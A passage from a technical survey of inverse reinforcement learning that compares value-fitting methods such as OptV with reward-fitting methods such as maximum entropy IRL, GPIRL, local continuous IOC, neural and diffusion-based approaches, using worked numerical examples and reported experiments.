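To test the rank prior, they learned a reward from the exact policy in an open grid and then used it in a grid with added barriers. The resulting policy had a log-likelihood score of −1.252 on the true expert's trajectories, compared with −1.250 for the true reward. Reusing the old policy scored −1.285. Two earlier methods, one of which assumed a constant reward, scored −1.324 and −1.355, so their rewards transferred worse than the policy itself. The true reward in this test had only two features, and an expert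 with more complicated preferences would fit the prior's assumption less well.

Instead of adding an assumption, one can observe the expert in a second environment. In the example with states A, B and C, suppose the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5. An indifferent expert still goes to B half the time, but an expert who likes B and dislikes the move now goes there only 40% of the time, because the later benefit is discounted more. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the expert under two sufficiently different discount factors or sets of dynamics determines the reward up to a constant. They add that if the environments are too similar, the equations become ill-conditioned and small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward.

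In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer choose the environment for each new demonstration. Their method first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the one where the expert's behaviour depends most on parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

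Pooling environments is harder for an observer who fits values, because each environment has its own value function. Requiring all the value functions to give the same q links them through a nonlinear equation, which removes OptV's convexity.

### Moving to new dynamics

An agent that keeps an old value function under new dynamics can act far from optimally. In the earlier problem, which has one ordinary state of cost 1 that the passive dynamics leave half the time, the state's value is 1.49. If the exit becomes harder to reach, so that the passive probability of leaving falls to 0.1, the state's cost is still 1 but its value rises to 2.90. An agent that keeps the old value leaves with probability 0.33 per step instead of the optimal 0.67, and its expected total cost is 3.62, which is 25% above the optimum.

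Osa and colleagues list this dependence on the dynamics as a disadvantage of Dvijotham and Todorov's approach, and add that value functions in continuous spaces may be harder to approximate than rewards. The Lucas critique, which Cao and colleagues cite, describes the same issue in economics. People change their decisions when a government changes its policy, so a model fitted to their old decisions can mispredict the new ones.

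A recovered reward transfers to a new environment only as well as it has been identified and estimated. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study the estimation. They first select one reward from the compatible set by fixing a normalisation, such as the average reward in each state. If this reward is estimated in the old environment and then used to solve the forward problem in the new one, errors from the first stage carry over in direct proportion. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which removes this first-order effect, although errors from limited data remain. Experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with the theory. The joint method needs old data that cover the states the new policy will visit. It also cannot correct a badly chosen normalisation, because two rewards that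 explain the old behaviour equally well may still lead to different actions in the new environment.

### The case for learning values

Dvijotham and Todorov accept that they solve a restricted class of problems, but consider it broad enough to include or approximate many physical systems. The fitted v already gives a controller, so an observer whose robot and surroundings stay the same does not need q. In that case, the second derivatives and the ambiguity in the cost cause no problems.

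In *An ensemble inverse optimal control approach for robotic task learning and adaptation*, Yin, Melo and colleagues (2018) similarly find a value function more tractable to learn than a cost, because recovering a cost means separating the expert's preferences from the effects of the dynamics. Their method groups demonstrations by style, such as different ways of writing a letter, and fits a quadratic value function to each group. If the passive dynamics are Gaussian with covariance Σ₀ and the quadratic has matrix Λ, the next state is also Gaussian, with covariance (Σ₀⁻¹ + Λ)⁻¹, so the integral over next states has an exact formula. Each quadratic has constant curvature and cannot produce ripples in the cost. Yin and colleagues expect such a value function to work on a robot with the same or slightly different dynamics. For larger changes, they suggest learning value functions for a range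 of dynamics and estimating which one applies.

When the dynamics change, an observer who first fitted a value function can compute q from it, smooth q by regression, and solve the forward problem only once, for the new environment.

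## Fitting the reward directly

Most inverse methods parameterise the cost or reward and solve the forward problem for each setting of the parameters. Dvijotham and Todorov wrote such an algorithm for LMDPs, called OptQ, and compared it with OptV.

### OptQ

In a first-exit problem, the desirability z(x) is a sum over all the paths that lead from x to a terminal state. Each path contributes its passive probability multiplied by exp(−the sum of its state costs). The probability that the optimal agent follows a particular path is that path's share of the sum. Leaving out the passive probabilities, which do not depend on q, the negative log-likelihood of a complete recorded path is

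L(q) = Σ q(xₜ) + log z(x₀)

where the sum runs over the states on the path and x₀ is the first of them. The slope with respect to the cost of a state y is the number of times the expert visited y minus the number of visits that the current costs predict.

For example, the ordinary state in the earlier two-state system has cost q and a passive exit probability of one half, so z = 1/(2exp(q) − 1). An expert who leaves this state on 816 of 1,000 occasions spends an average of 1.225 steps there per run. At q = 0, the model predicts 2 steps, so the slope is −0.775 per run and the search raises q. At q = 1, the model predicts 1.225 steps and the slope is zero.

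Every new guess at q requires solving a system of linear equations for z, with one unknown per ordinary state. OptV avoids this because the values already summarise all future costs. Dvijotham and Todorov also found OptQ's Hessian too cumbersome to compute, so they used BFGS, a close relative of L-BFGS. In their grid world, OptQ produced the same result as OptV but took about 20 times as long. The forward problem is harder in most other models than in an LMDP, so the slowdown could well be larger there.

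L is convex in q when the data consist of complete paths, because log z(x₀) is a log-sum-exp function of the costs and the other terms are linear. The loss for a single move from x to x' is q(x) + log z(x) − log z(x'), and its last term is concave. Adding the loss for the next move on the path cancels that term, but if that move is missing from the data, the total loss may not be convex. OptV's loss, however, is convex for any collection of transitions.

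The two algorithms have the same solution with lookup tables but generally not with features, because costs are not linear in the value weights. Dvijotham and Todorov therefore advise against learning q directly, even when the observer wants cost features.

### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The best-known method that fits a reward directly comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier methods looked for a policy whose average feature totals match the expert's, such as the miles driven on each type of road. Many policies satisfy this requirement. Ziebart and colleagues choose the probability distribution over paths that matches the totals and otherwise has the highest entropy, so that it expresses no preference the data do not call for. In a deterministic environment, this gives

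P(path) = exp(reward of path) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible paths. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed feature totals minus the expected ones. Computing the expected totals takes a backward pass through the states, which finds Z and the action probabilities, and a forward pass, which finds how often the agent would visit each state.

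Ziebart and colleagues derived this model as a way to estimate probabilities, without naming a control problem that the expert might be solving. Dvijotham and Todorov supplied one, the LMDP, whose path probabilities have the same form multiplied by the probability of the path under the passive dynamics. They argue that the two models agree if the passive dynamics are uniform, so the maximum entropy method is a special case of OptQ. The maximum entropy method's backward pass amounts to solving the forward problem.

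The agreement is exact only if every state has the same number of successors. Suppose a driver at A can take a direct road to B or a road that later splits into two, and all three routes have the same total cost. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. Under uniform passive dynamics, the driver takes the direct road half the time and each of the other routes a quarter of the time, and with equal costs the optimal LMDP agent does the same. Lowering the cost of every state with k successors by log k restores the equal probabilities. A lookup table of costs can include this correction, but a cost function built from a few broad features may not be able to.

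Dvijotham and Todorov consider the restriction to uniform passive dynamics serious for physical systems, which tend to move in particular ways without any control. It matters less for drivers choosing roads, the problem that motivated Ziebart and colleagues. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, and represented the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 states. The reward had 22 features, such as the distance driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 test trips, the most likely route under the fitted model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The fastest route according to estimated travel times shared 72.4%, and the route chosen by the best version of an earlier inverse method shared 77.7%. To save time, Ziebart and colleagues compared each recorded route with a fixed set of reasonably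 good routes instead of every possible route.

### The gradient for a tunable reward

When actions have random outcomes, the 2008 method relies on an approximation. A later version, maximum causal entropy, assigns probabilities to actions instead of whole paths:

V(x) = log Σ exp Q(x, a)

Q(x, a) = r(x, a; θ) + α × expected V(x')

π(a|x) = exp( Q(x, a) − V(x) )

Here V is a soft value function, which replaces the maximum over actions with the logarithm of a sum. Higher values are better. Q(x, a) is the value of taking action a first, and α is the discount factor. The vector θ contains all the reward's parameters, including its weights and the positions and widths of its basis functions.

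The log-likelihood of a recorded action is Q(x, a) − V(x), so its gradient needs the derivatives of both. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives them for tasks with a deadline, and *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) does so for discounted ones. Differentiating the first two equations gives

∂V(x)/∂θ = Σ π(a|x) ∂Q(x, a)/∂θ

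∂Q(x, a)/∂θ = ∂r(x, a; θ)/∂θ + α × expected ∂V(x')/∂θ

Substituting each equation into the other, one step further into the future each time, leaves

∂V(x)/∂θ = expected sum over t of αᵗ ∂r(xₜ, aₜ; θ)/∂θ

where the agent starts at x and follows π. This is the value the current policy would have if ∂r/∂θ were the reward. The policy also changes when θ changes, but no term for this appears. The reason is the same as for the weights in OptVA: π already maximises expected reward plus entropy, so a small change in π has no first-order effect on V.

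For example, suppose an agent chooses between ending at position 1 and ending at position 2, with α = 0.9. The reward is a Gaussian bump with height 1, standard deviation 1 and centre m = 0. The rewards at the two positions are 0.61 and 0.14, so the agent chooses position 1 with probability 0.60. Their derivatives with respect to m are 0.61 and 0.27. The average derivative under the policy, discounted once, is 0.43. A recorded choice of position 1 therefore adds 0.9 × 0.61 − 0.43 = 0.12 to the gradient, and the search moves the bump to the right, which makes position 1 more likely.

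OptVA's shape gradient also subtracts an expected derivative from an observed one, but its expectation covers only the next state. When fitting the reward directly, the expectation covers the whole future, and the program must solve the forward problem to obtain π before it can compute that expectation. The problem is still non-convex, so a reward bump can get stuck in the wrong place, as a value bump can.

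Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, prove a similar result for ordinary optimal values. Optimal values have kinks where the best action changes, but the formula holds for almost every θ. They describe the need to solve many MDPs as a significant barrier and suggest running two gradual procedures side by side, since a small change in the reward usually changes the solution only slightly. The 2022 maximum-likelihood method works this way, alternating one policy improvement with one reward update. However, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), which sorts a mixed group of experts by their rewards, still has to solve a planning problem for every reward it tries.

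### Gaussian-process rewards

In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) fit a reward that can be a nonlinear function of the features, and they also learn which features matter. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which a function's values at any set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance between each pair of values.

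The method, GPIRL, chooses n inducing points, which are particular combinations of feature values, and treats the rewards u at those points as unknowns. Its kernel is

k(x, y) = β exp( −½ Σ Λₖ(xₖ − yₖ)² )

where xₖ is the value of feature k, β sets the overall variance and Λₖ is the relevance weight of feature k. If Λₖ is zero, points that differ only in feature k must have the same reward. If it is large, even a small difference in that feature allows a different reward.

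The reward at any other point is the Gaussian process's average prediction given u. If K is the matrix of kernel values between inducing points, this is

r(x) = Σ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with c = K⁻¹u

The fitted reward is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps. Their centres stay fixed at the inducing points, while their widths adapt to the data, with one width per feature shared by all the bumps. OptVA's bases are more flexible because each has its own centre and shape. The rewards u at the inducing points do not determine the reward between them, and a full calculation would average over all the possible values. That average is an integral with no closed form, so Levine and colleagues use only the mean prediction.

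GPIRL maximises the sum of two log-likelihoods. The first is the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, ΣQ − V, which requires the forward solution for r. The second is the log-probability of u under the Gaussian process:

−½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| − (n/2) log 2π + log prior(Λ, β)

The first term penalises rewards that do not fit the kernel. Suppose two inducing points differ by 2 in a single feature, have rewards of 1 and −1, and β = 1. With Λ = 1, the penalty is 1.2. With Λ = 0.01, the points are nearly identical under the kernel, and the penalty rises to 50.5. The second term favours simple kernels, in which the points are strongly correlated. It contributes 0.01 when Λ = 1 and 1.62 when Λ = 0.01.

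L-BFGS adjusts u, Λ and β together. Each step builds and inverts K, and the inversion time grows with the cube of n, so using every state as an inducing point is impractical in large problems. Levine and colleagues instead use the feature values of the demonstrated states and some random states. They note that two well-placed points would be enough for a reward with two constant regions, but an observer does not know in advance where to put them.

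### Blocking degenerate kernels

In ordinary Gaussian-process regression the outputs are data, but GPIRL has to learn them, so maximising the likelihood could drive the reward to zero everywhere and the likelihood to infinity. If all the rewards in u shrink to zero, the first term vanishes. The relevance weights can then shrink towards zero as well, which makes the inducing points perfectly correlated and sends −½ log|K| to infinity. Shrinking β has the same effect.

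Levine and colleagues take two precautions. First, they assume a little noise in the positions of the inducing points, which multiplies the kernel between different points by exp(−σ² Σ Λₖ), with 2σ² fixed at 0.01. Two points that differ only in irrelevant features then no longer make K singular, as long as at least one feature is relevant. This does not prevent all the weights from shrinking together, so they also add a prior,

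−½ tr(K⁻²) − Σ log(Λₖ + 1)

Its first part is half the sum of the squared entries of K⁻¹, which become very large when one inducing point's reward nearly determines another's. In the example above, ignoring the noise, this part is 1.1 for Λ = 1 and about 1,275 for Λ = 0.01, far more than the 1.62 that the simpler kernel gains. The second part pushes most relevance weights towards zero, so that the reward depends on few features.

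A kernel with one width per feature suits smooth rewards but not rewards with sudden steps. For these, Levine and colleagues first pass each feature through an S-shaped curve,

w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/ℓ))

and learn m and ℓ with the other parameters. With m = 3 and ℓ = 0.25, distances of 2.5 and 3.5 become 0.12 and 0.88, while 6 and 7 both become almost exactly 1. The reward can therefore change quickly around 3 and hardly at all beyond 6. A third parameter adds noise in the flat parts of the curve to prevent new degeneracies.

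The likelihood is generally not convex when the kernel is learned, and the warped kernel makes this worse. As ℓ shrinks, the gradient with respect to m approaches zero, as it does for a sharp border between OptVA's bases that lies far from the data. If m is still in the wrong place, the search stops there. Levine and colleagues found that the warped kernel needed a few random restarts to find a good optimum consistently.

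### Objectworld and the highway

Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL in objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid with randomly placed coloured objects. Each object has an inner and an outer colour. The reward is positive in cells that are both within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of outer colour 2, negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero elsewhere. The features are distances to the nearest object of each colour, most of which are irrelevant to the reward. No weighted sum of these distances can represent the reward, because the effect of being near outer colour 1 depends on whether outer colour 2 is also near.

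They ran each setting 8 times with different random grids, using demonstrations of eight steps. To score a learned reward, they computed the best policy for it and measured how much true reward this policy lost compared with the optimum. They did this in the original grid and in four new ones with the objects in different places. With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL's rewards led to policies as good as those from the true reward. GPIRL also performed well with up to 12 colours, of which only two mattered. The maximum entropy method and an earlier method that builds its own features did consistently worse.

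The task was to drive fast on a simulated three-lane highway without exceeding twice the speed of traffic near police vehicles. With features divided into distance bins, GPIRL was modestly better than the other methods on the original road and much better on new ones. The other methods had apparently learned rewards that depended on the wrong features but happened to work on the original road. The results were similar with demonstrations from human drivers, whose mistakes were not generated by the model's formula.

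Levine and colleagues say they chose these tasks to be hard for linear rewards, and that the maximum entropy method should do about as well as theirs when good linear features are available. The tests therefore show the benefit of a nonlinear reward when the observer knows the relevant measurements but not how they combine. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) stack several Gaussian-process layers to learn more abstract features from the measurements.

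### A local approximation

GPIRL's experiments used small discrete worlds, where a program can solve the forward problem exactly. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) avoids solving the forward problem in full by considering only paths close to each demonstration.

Their method assumes deterministic dynamics and a fixed number of steps. Put all the actions of a demonstration into one vector u with d entries, and let R(u) be the total reward of the resulting path. The maximum entropy model gives u a probability density of exp(R(u)) divided by the integral of exp(R) over all possible action sequences. Levine and Koltun replace R with its quadratic approximation around the demonstration, which has gradient g and Hessian H. The integral then has a formula, and the log-likelihood becomes

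½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π

The first term is largest when the gradient is zero, meaning that small changes in the actions would not improve the path. The second is larger when the reward falls steeply on all sides of the path. Suppose there is one action u with reward −½κ(u − c)², and the expert chooses 0.8 and 1.2 in two demonstrations. The best fit has c = 1 and κ = 25, which is one divided by the variance of the choices.

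If a demonstration lies in a valley of the current reward, log|−H| may be undefined. To handle this, Levine and Koltun add an artificial feature that curves the reward downwards, double its weight until every demonstration lies on a peak, and gradually force the weight back to zero during the search. They also linearise the dynamics around the demonstration, which reduces the time needed to solve for H⁻¹g from usually cubic to linear in the path length.

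Levine and Koltun's method requires the expert to be only locally optimal, so a driver who takes every turn well on a poor route can still supply useful data. A method that assumes global optimality has to find a reward that also accounts for the choice of route. In a navigation task with locally optimal demonstrations, Levine and Koltun's method converged to the correct policy, but OptV and the maximum entropy method did not. However, the local method learns nothing from the expert's choice of route, even when that choice is informative.

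They also tested simulated robot arms with two to eight links, which have 4 to 16 state variables. The rewards they recovered did not become noticeably worse as the number of links grew. For comparison, they ran OptV with value features adapted by Dvijotham and Todorov's procedure, which in effect tested OptVA with four or more state variables. It did badly, and even with two links the reward it recovered did not generalise to new starting positions.

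The comparison put OptV at a disadvantage in several ways. The linear version of the local method had a grid of 25 Gaussian reward features that suited the true reward. The demonstrations were optimal paths in a deterministic system rather than random transitions from an LMDP. The score depended on the recovered reward, which magnifies small errors in the values, rather than on the controller that the values give directly. Even so, the result is evidence against relying on adapted value bases to recover a reward in higher dimensions.

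The method learned rewards for aggressive, evasive and tailgating driving from sixteen 13-second human demonstrations of each style in a driving simulator. The learned aggressive policy averaged 158.1 km/h, against 158.2 km/h for the human in held-out demonstrations. The tailgating policy matched the human less closely, averaging 97.5 km/h against 115.3 km/h. The method needs reward features with usable derivatives, so it is poorly suited to features with sudden steps, like those in objectworld.

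### Very wide neural rewards

A neural network can replace the designed features, but its likelihood is not concave in its parameters, and a search could stop at a poor solution. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, prove that this problem disappears as a certain kind of network becomes very wide. Their reward is

r(x; θ) = (1/m) Σ bⱼ max(0, θⱼ·x)

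where x describes a state and action, m is the number of hidden units, and each bⱼ is randomly set to 1 or −1 and never changes. Training adjusts only the vectors θⱼ.

In the proof, the log-likelihood is the expert's total reward minus the largest total of reward and entropy that any policy can achieve. For a fixed policy, this difference is linear in the reward. As m grows, the reward becomes nearly linear in θ, because training hardly changes which units are active for a given input. The objective is then concave up to an error that shrinks as 1/√m, so any point where the gradient is zero is close to a global optimum. In this limit, the network behaves like a weighted sum of fixed random features. The guarantee depends on having so many basis functions that training does not need to change them, so it does not extend to a small network that has to adapt its features.

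The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many actions and that the influence of the starting state decays geometrically under every policy. The distribution of inputs must not concentrate too heavily around particular directions, and a regularity condition must hold so that the estimated soft values have a unique solution. The algorithm updates the soft values and the reward once each per round, with different step sizes. The number of steps it needs grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε takes 256 times as many steps.

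Zhang and colleagues say the result recovers the true reward, but their bound for finite data is on the gap in log-likelihood, and two different rewards can have the same likelihood. In experiments on four simulated robots, with one expert trajectory each, their method beat four other methods on three of the tasks, sometimes narrowly. On a four-legged robot it scored 4,920, and the expert scored 5,926. These experiments used continuous actions and networks with two layers of 64 units, so the theorem does not explain their success.

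### Distance to a learned point

By contrast, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use only one basis function, with a learned position. The reward is −½d², where d is the distance from a state's feature vector to that position. They measure d in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with radius, so the effect of one feature depends on the others. With ordinary distance, each feature would contribute separately. For example, with two features, curvature −1 and the learned position at the origin, moving one unit away in either feature alone lowers the reward by 0.39. Moving one unit in both lowers it by 0.66, rather than by 0.78, the sum of the separate effects.

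In a 32-by-32 objectworld with 50 objects, tested 16 times per setting, the hyperbolic rewards outperformed a linear reward, the ordinary distance and a neural network. They also did so in four new environments. Rusu and colleagues did not compare them with GPIRL, the method for which Levine and colleagues introduced objectworld, so the test does not show which of the two handles such rewards better.

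They also fitted the paths of visitors to a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles, using the visitor's position and the distances to 13 exhibits as features. The hyperbolic reward predicted the test paths more accurately than the neural network, although it had 15 parameters and the network had 1,601. This comparison is weak because it used 18 training paths and only four test paths. Across all 78 pairs of exhibits, those with a stronger interaction in the fitted reward also tended to be ones that the same visitors approached closely, even after allowing for the distance between exhibits.

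### Reward features and value features

Levine and Koltun object that OptV needs good value bases, which are hard to construct and do not carry over from one domain to another. A designer can often list reward features for driving, such as speed and distance to other cars, and reuse them on a new road. The highway results support this. Dvijotham and Todorov reply that fitting the reward directly also requires value or policy features for the forward solver, which in their view makes its feature problem harder than OptV's.

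The reply is strongest for continuous problems in which the program needs a complete policy. If the solver's value features cannot represent a narrow valley, even the true reward produces the wrong predicted behaviour, and the fit will distort the reward to compensate. In a small discrete world, the solver can store values in a table and needs no value features. Levine and Koltun's local method needs none either, because it uses only the derivatives of the reward and the dynamics along each demonstration. Using a neural network for the soft values avoids choosing features by hand, but the network still has to learn accurate values for a reward that keeps changing.

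## Neural networks and other flexible value models

Several later methods fit values before rewards, as Dvijotham and Todorov did, or do something similar, but they replace the Gaussian bases with more flexible functions.

### A network as a set of bases

In a network with a linear last layer, each unit in the layer before it acts as a basis function fᵢ(x; θ), so v(x) = Σ wᵢfᵢ(x; θ), as in OptVA. OptVA's model is itself a small network, with one layer that turns s(x) into normalised Gaussians and another that applies the weights. A larger network builds its bases in several layers and has many more shape parameters. With four state variables, two hidden layers of 256 units have 67,072 shape parameters, while ten OptVA bases have 150.

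This flexibility has disadvantages. The most common type of unit outputs max(0, a·x + c), which is zero on one side of a boundary and rises without limit on the other. It has no width to inspect and no centre that K-means could place, so training starts from random parameters. The fitted values can also grow without limit outside the data, whereas a sum of normalised Gaussians stays bounded.

Solving exactly for the weights also becomes harder. Newman and colleagues extended variable projection to networks, but most networks learn from small random batches. A batch of 256 transitions cannot reliably determine 256 weights, and an exact solution would mostly fit noise. The neural methods below therefore update all layers together.

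### Rewards and values in one function

Li and Burdick (2017), in *A Function Approximation Method for Model-based High-Dimensional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit a single function F that combines a state's reward with the discounted value of what follows. Higher values are better here:

F(x) = r(x) + αV(x)

The inputs are the recorded states and actions, the discount factor α and the transition probabilities at the visited states. Everything else follows from F:

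Q(x, a) = Σ P(x'|x, a) F(x')

V(x) = max over actions of Q(x, a)

r(x) = F(x) − αV(x)

The Bellman equation therefore holds for any F, just as any v in OptV is optimal for some cost, so the search never requires solving a forward problem. In the model, the expert takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(x, a)), where β sets how reliably the expert chooses good actions. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions. It is convex if F is a weighted sum of fixed bases, but not if F is a deeper network.

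If each action leads with certainty to a different next state, this loss is the same as OptV's with uniform passive dynamics and v replaced by −βF. In the earlier example, where an expert in state A goes to B 80 times and to C 20 times, both methods give a difference of log 4 between B and C when β = 1.

The reward step is less consistent, because V is calculated as if the expert always takes the best action, while the likelihood allows for other choices. With F(B) = 1.39 and F(C) = 0, V(A) is 1.39, but the values of the expert's actual choices average 1.11. With α = 0.9, using the maximum instead of this average lowers the reward of A by 0.25. Li and Burdick mention that a soft maximum could replace the ordinary one.

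They also write that every well-fitted F gives the same values and rewards for the recorded state-action pairs. This is incorrect, because adding 1 to F everywhere leaves the likelihood unchanged and raises every reward by 1 − α.

The test of the method used a four-dimensional grid with 10,000 states and 81 actions, and 200,000 trajectories of length 10. The correlation between true and recovered rewards rose with the size of the network, and widening the layers helped more than adding layers. The data averaged about 200 moves per state, so the test shows that a network can represent the function but not that it can learn it from scarce data.

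The second test used recordings of surgeons operating a robot, with 38 continuous state variables. K-means grouped the movements into 10,000 actions, and the transitions came from physical laws. After training on experts, the model predicted the actions of experienced operators better than those of novices on knot tying, needle passing and suturing. This is useful for assessing skill, but it tests the predicted actions, not the rewards.

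### Value functions that guarantee stability

A flexible value function can have a spurious local minimum, where a controller may get stuck. Tesfazgi, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this with a constraint. They assume that the expert always reaches a single target state and that the system follows x' = f(x) + g(x)u plus noise, where f and g are known and the noise vanishes at the target.

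The constraint requires V to be a Lyapunov function, meaning that V falls on average at every step until the system reaches the target. If such a function exists, the controlled system is stable. Any such function is also an optimal value function for some meaningful cost.

The controller has an explicit formula,

u = −η g(x)ᵀ∇V(f(x))

where η is a fixed positive number. Like the optimal control in a linearly-solvable diffusion, it pushes the state down the slope of V. Suppose that x' = x + u and V = x². With η = 0.2, the control is −0.4x, so the next state is 0.6x and V falls to 0.36x². With η = 1.2, the next state is −1.4x and V rises, which the constraint forbids. The constraint also excludes any false valley where the controlled system would come to rest.

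The data are recorded states, and the loss is the squared error in predicting each next state, weighted by the inverse of the noise covariance, plus a penalty on the size of V. The fitted V is a weighted sum of bump-like kernels centred on the recorded states and on a grid. At each grid point, V must fall by a margin large enough to guarantee that it also falls between the points, except in a small neighbourhood of the target.

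The loss is quadratic in the weights, but the constraint isn't convex, because the next state depends on V through the controller. *Stable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds V from sums of squared polynomials instead and obtains a convex problem.

The 2021 method does not produce a reward function. Its controller formula is not generally optimal, so V need not be the expert's value function, and many cost functions are compatible with the same V. Tesfazgi and colleagues tested the method on a linear system with a quadratic cost, using 120 recorded moves. The contours of V had the right shape only where there were data. They then applied the method to four human trajectories, with 44 points in total, in a plane with areas to avoid. The controller reached the target from anywhere in the allowed region, and its paths reflected the preferences in the demonstrations.

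That is very little data, and much of the success comes from the stability constraint, which also applies to states the human never visited. But the method cannot represent the metronome, which never settles at one state. The grid also becomes too large in higher dimensions, as does the grid for OptVA's integral.

### Classification, then regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) introduces GenPQR, which estimates the policy before estimating any values. It needs recorded states, actions and next states, but no model of the dynamics. The expert maximises expected discounted reward plus entropy, as in the maximum causal entropy model.

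The method relies on a simple fact. If the reward is log π(a|x), the soft value of every state is log Σ π(a|x) = log 1 = 0, and π is the optimal policy. A classifier that predicts the expert's actions therefore already supplies a reward that explains them. Many other rewards explain them too, so the user has to choose a normalisation,

Σ μ(a|x) r(x, a) = g(x)

Here μ is a chosen distribution over actions and g is the known average reward under it. A common choice sets the reward of doing nothing to zero. GenPQR then works in three steps:

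1. Train a classifier to estimate log π(a|x).
2. Solve Q(x, a) = log π(a|x) − g(x) + α × expected Σ μ(a'|x') Q(x', a') by repeated regression.
3. Compute r(x, a) = Q(x, a) − Σ μ(a'|x) Q(x, a') + g(x).

The equation in step 2 is linear because μ is fixed and there is no maximum over actions. In each round, the program computes the right-hand side from the current Q and the recorded next states, then fits a new Q to the results by least squares.

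Suppose an expert leaves a state with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays, and the task ends when it leaves. Let α = 0.9 and set the reward for leaving to zero. Then Q(leave) = log 0.8 = −0.22 and Q(stay) = log 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.22) = −1.81. Subtracting Q(leave) gives a reward of −1.59 for staying. If the two rewards must average zero instead, the same behaviour gives 1.44 for leaving and −1.44 for staying.

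The paper proves that, under the same dynamics and discount factor, log π gives the same differences in value between policies as the normalised reward. Steps 2 and 3 are therefore unnecessary for comparing policies under those conditions, but they matter when the dynamics change or when someone wants to interpret the reward itself.

The main comparison was with DeepPQR, an earlier method that requires one action with a known reward and learns its value from recordings of that action alone. The simulated problem had five state variables and five actions. Both methods used the same estimated policy, and each result is an average over 100 runs.

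| Trajectories | Action with known reward | DeepPQR, mean squared reward error | GenPQR, mean squared reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Rare | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | Rare | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | Common | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage is large when the reference action is rare and small when it is common. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. GenPQR can also obtain g from a second dataset that records outcomes without actions. In a problem with 20 actions, adding 5,000 such trajectories cut the error from 0.44 to 0.21.

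Rare actions remain a weakness. If an action's true probability is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.01, the natural logarithm is off by 2.3, and the error bound grows as the smallest action probability shrinks. The data must also cover the actions that μ chooses and the states they lead to.

### Learning from the slope of the log-policy

With continuous actions, step 1 of GenPQR needs a probability density instead of a classifier. Diffusion policies, which robotics researchers often use to imitate demonstrations, offer a different starting point. They generate actions by gradually removing random noise. A diffusion policy estimates the gradient of log π(a|x) with respect to the action, but does not output log π(a|x) itself.

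Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, use this gradient to recover a reward. Their method, LFIRL, assumes that the expert maximises reward but pays for departing from a reference policy μ. The optimal policy is

π(a|x) = μ(a|x) exp( (Q(x, a) − V(x)) / ε )

where ε sets the price of departing from μ. This has the same form as the optimal policy in an LMDP, with actions in place of next states and μ in place of the passive dynamics. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the action gives

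∇ log π(a|x) = ∇ log μ(a|x) + ∇Q(x, a)/ε

V(x) drops out because it does not depend on the action. If μ is uniform, the slope of log π is the slope of Q divided by ε.

*Learning a Diffusion Model Policy from Rewards via Q-Score Matching* (Psenka, Escontrela and colleagues) had studied the forward problem, training a diffusion policy from known rewards. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the identity to demonstrations four months before LFIRL. Its method recovers Q only up to an unknown constant for each state, so it can rank the actions within a state but cannot compare states. LFIRL adds a step that chooses this constant.

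### The three stages of LFIRL

LFIRL's inputs are demonstrations with actions, a second set of trajectories from μ, the discount factor and a list of terminal states. It needs no model of the dynamics and does not interact with the environment during training.

Before the first stage, a diffusion policy learns to predict the noise added to expert actions. If the noise has standard deviation s and the policy predicts it in units of s, dividing the prediction by −s estimates the gradient of the log-density of the noisy actions. When s is small, this is close to the gradient for the expert's original actions.

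For example, suppose the expert's actions in some state have mean 2 and variance 0.25. The slope of log π is −4(a − 2), so with μ uniform and ε = 1, Q is −2(a − 2)² plus an unknown constant. The diffusion process shrinks each action slightly before adding noise. With s = 0.1, the estimated slope is −3.88(a − 1.99), which is nearly right. With s = 0.5, it is −2.29(a − 1.73), so the estimated Q is too flat and peaks at 1.73 instead of 2. In the smallest test maze, multiplying the default noise by eight lowered the success rate from 0.98 to 0.68.

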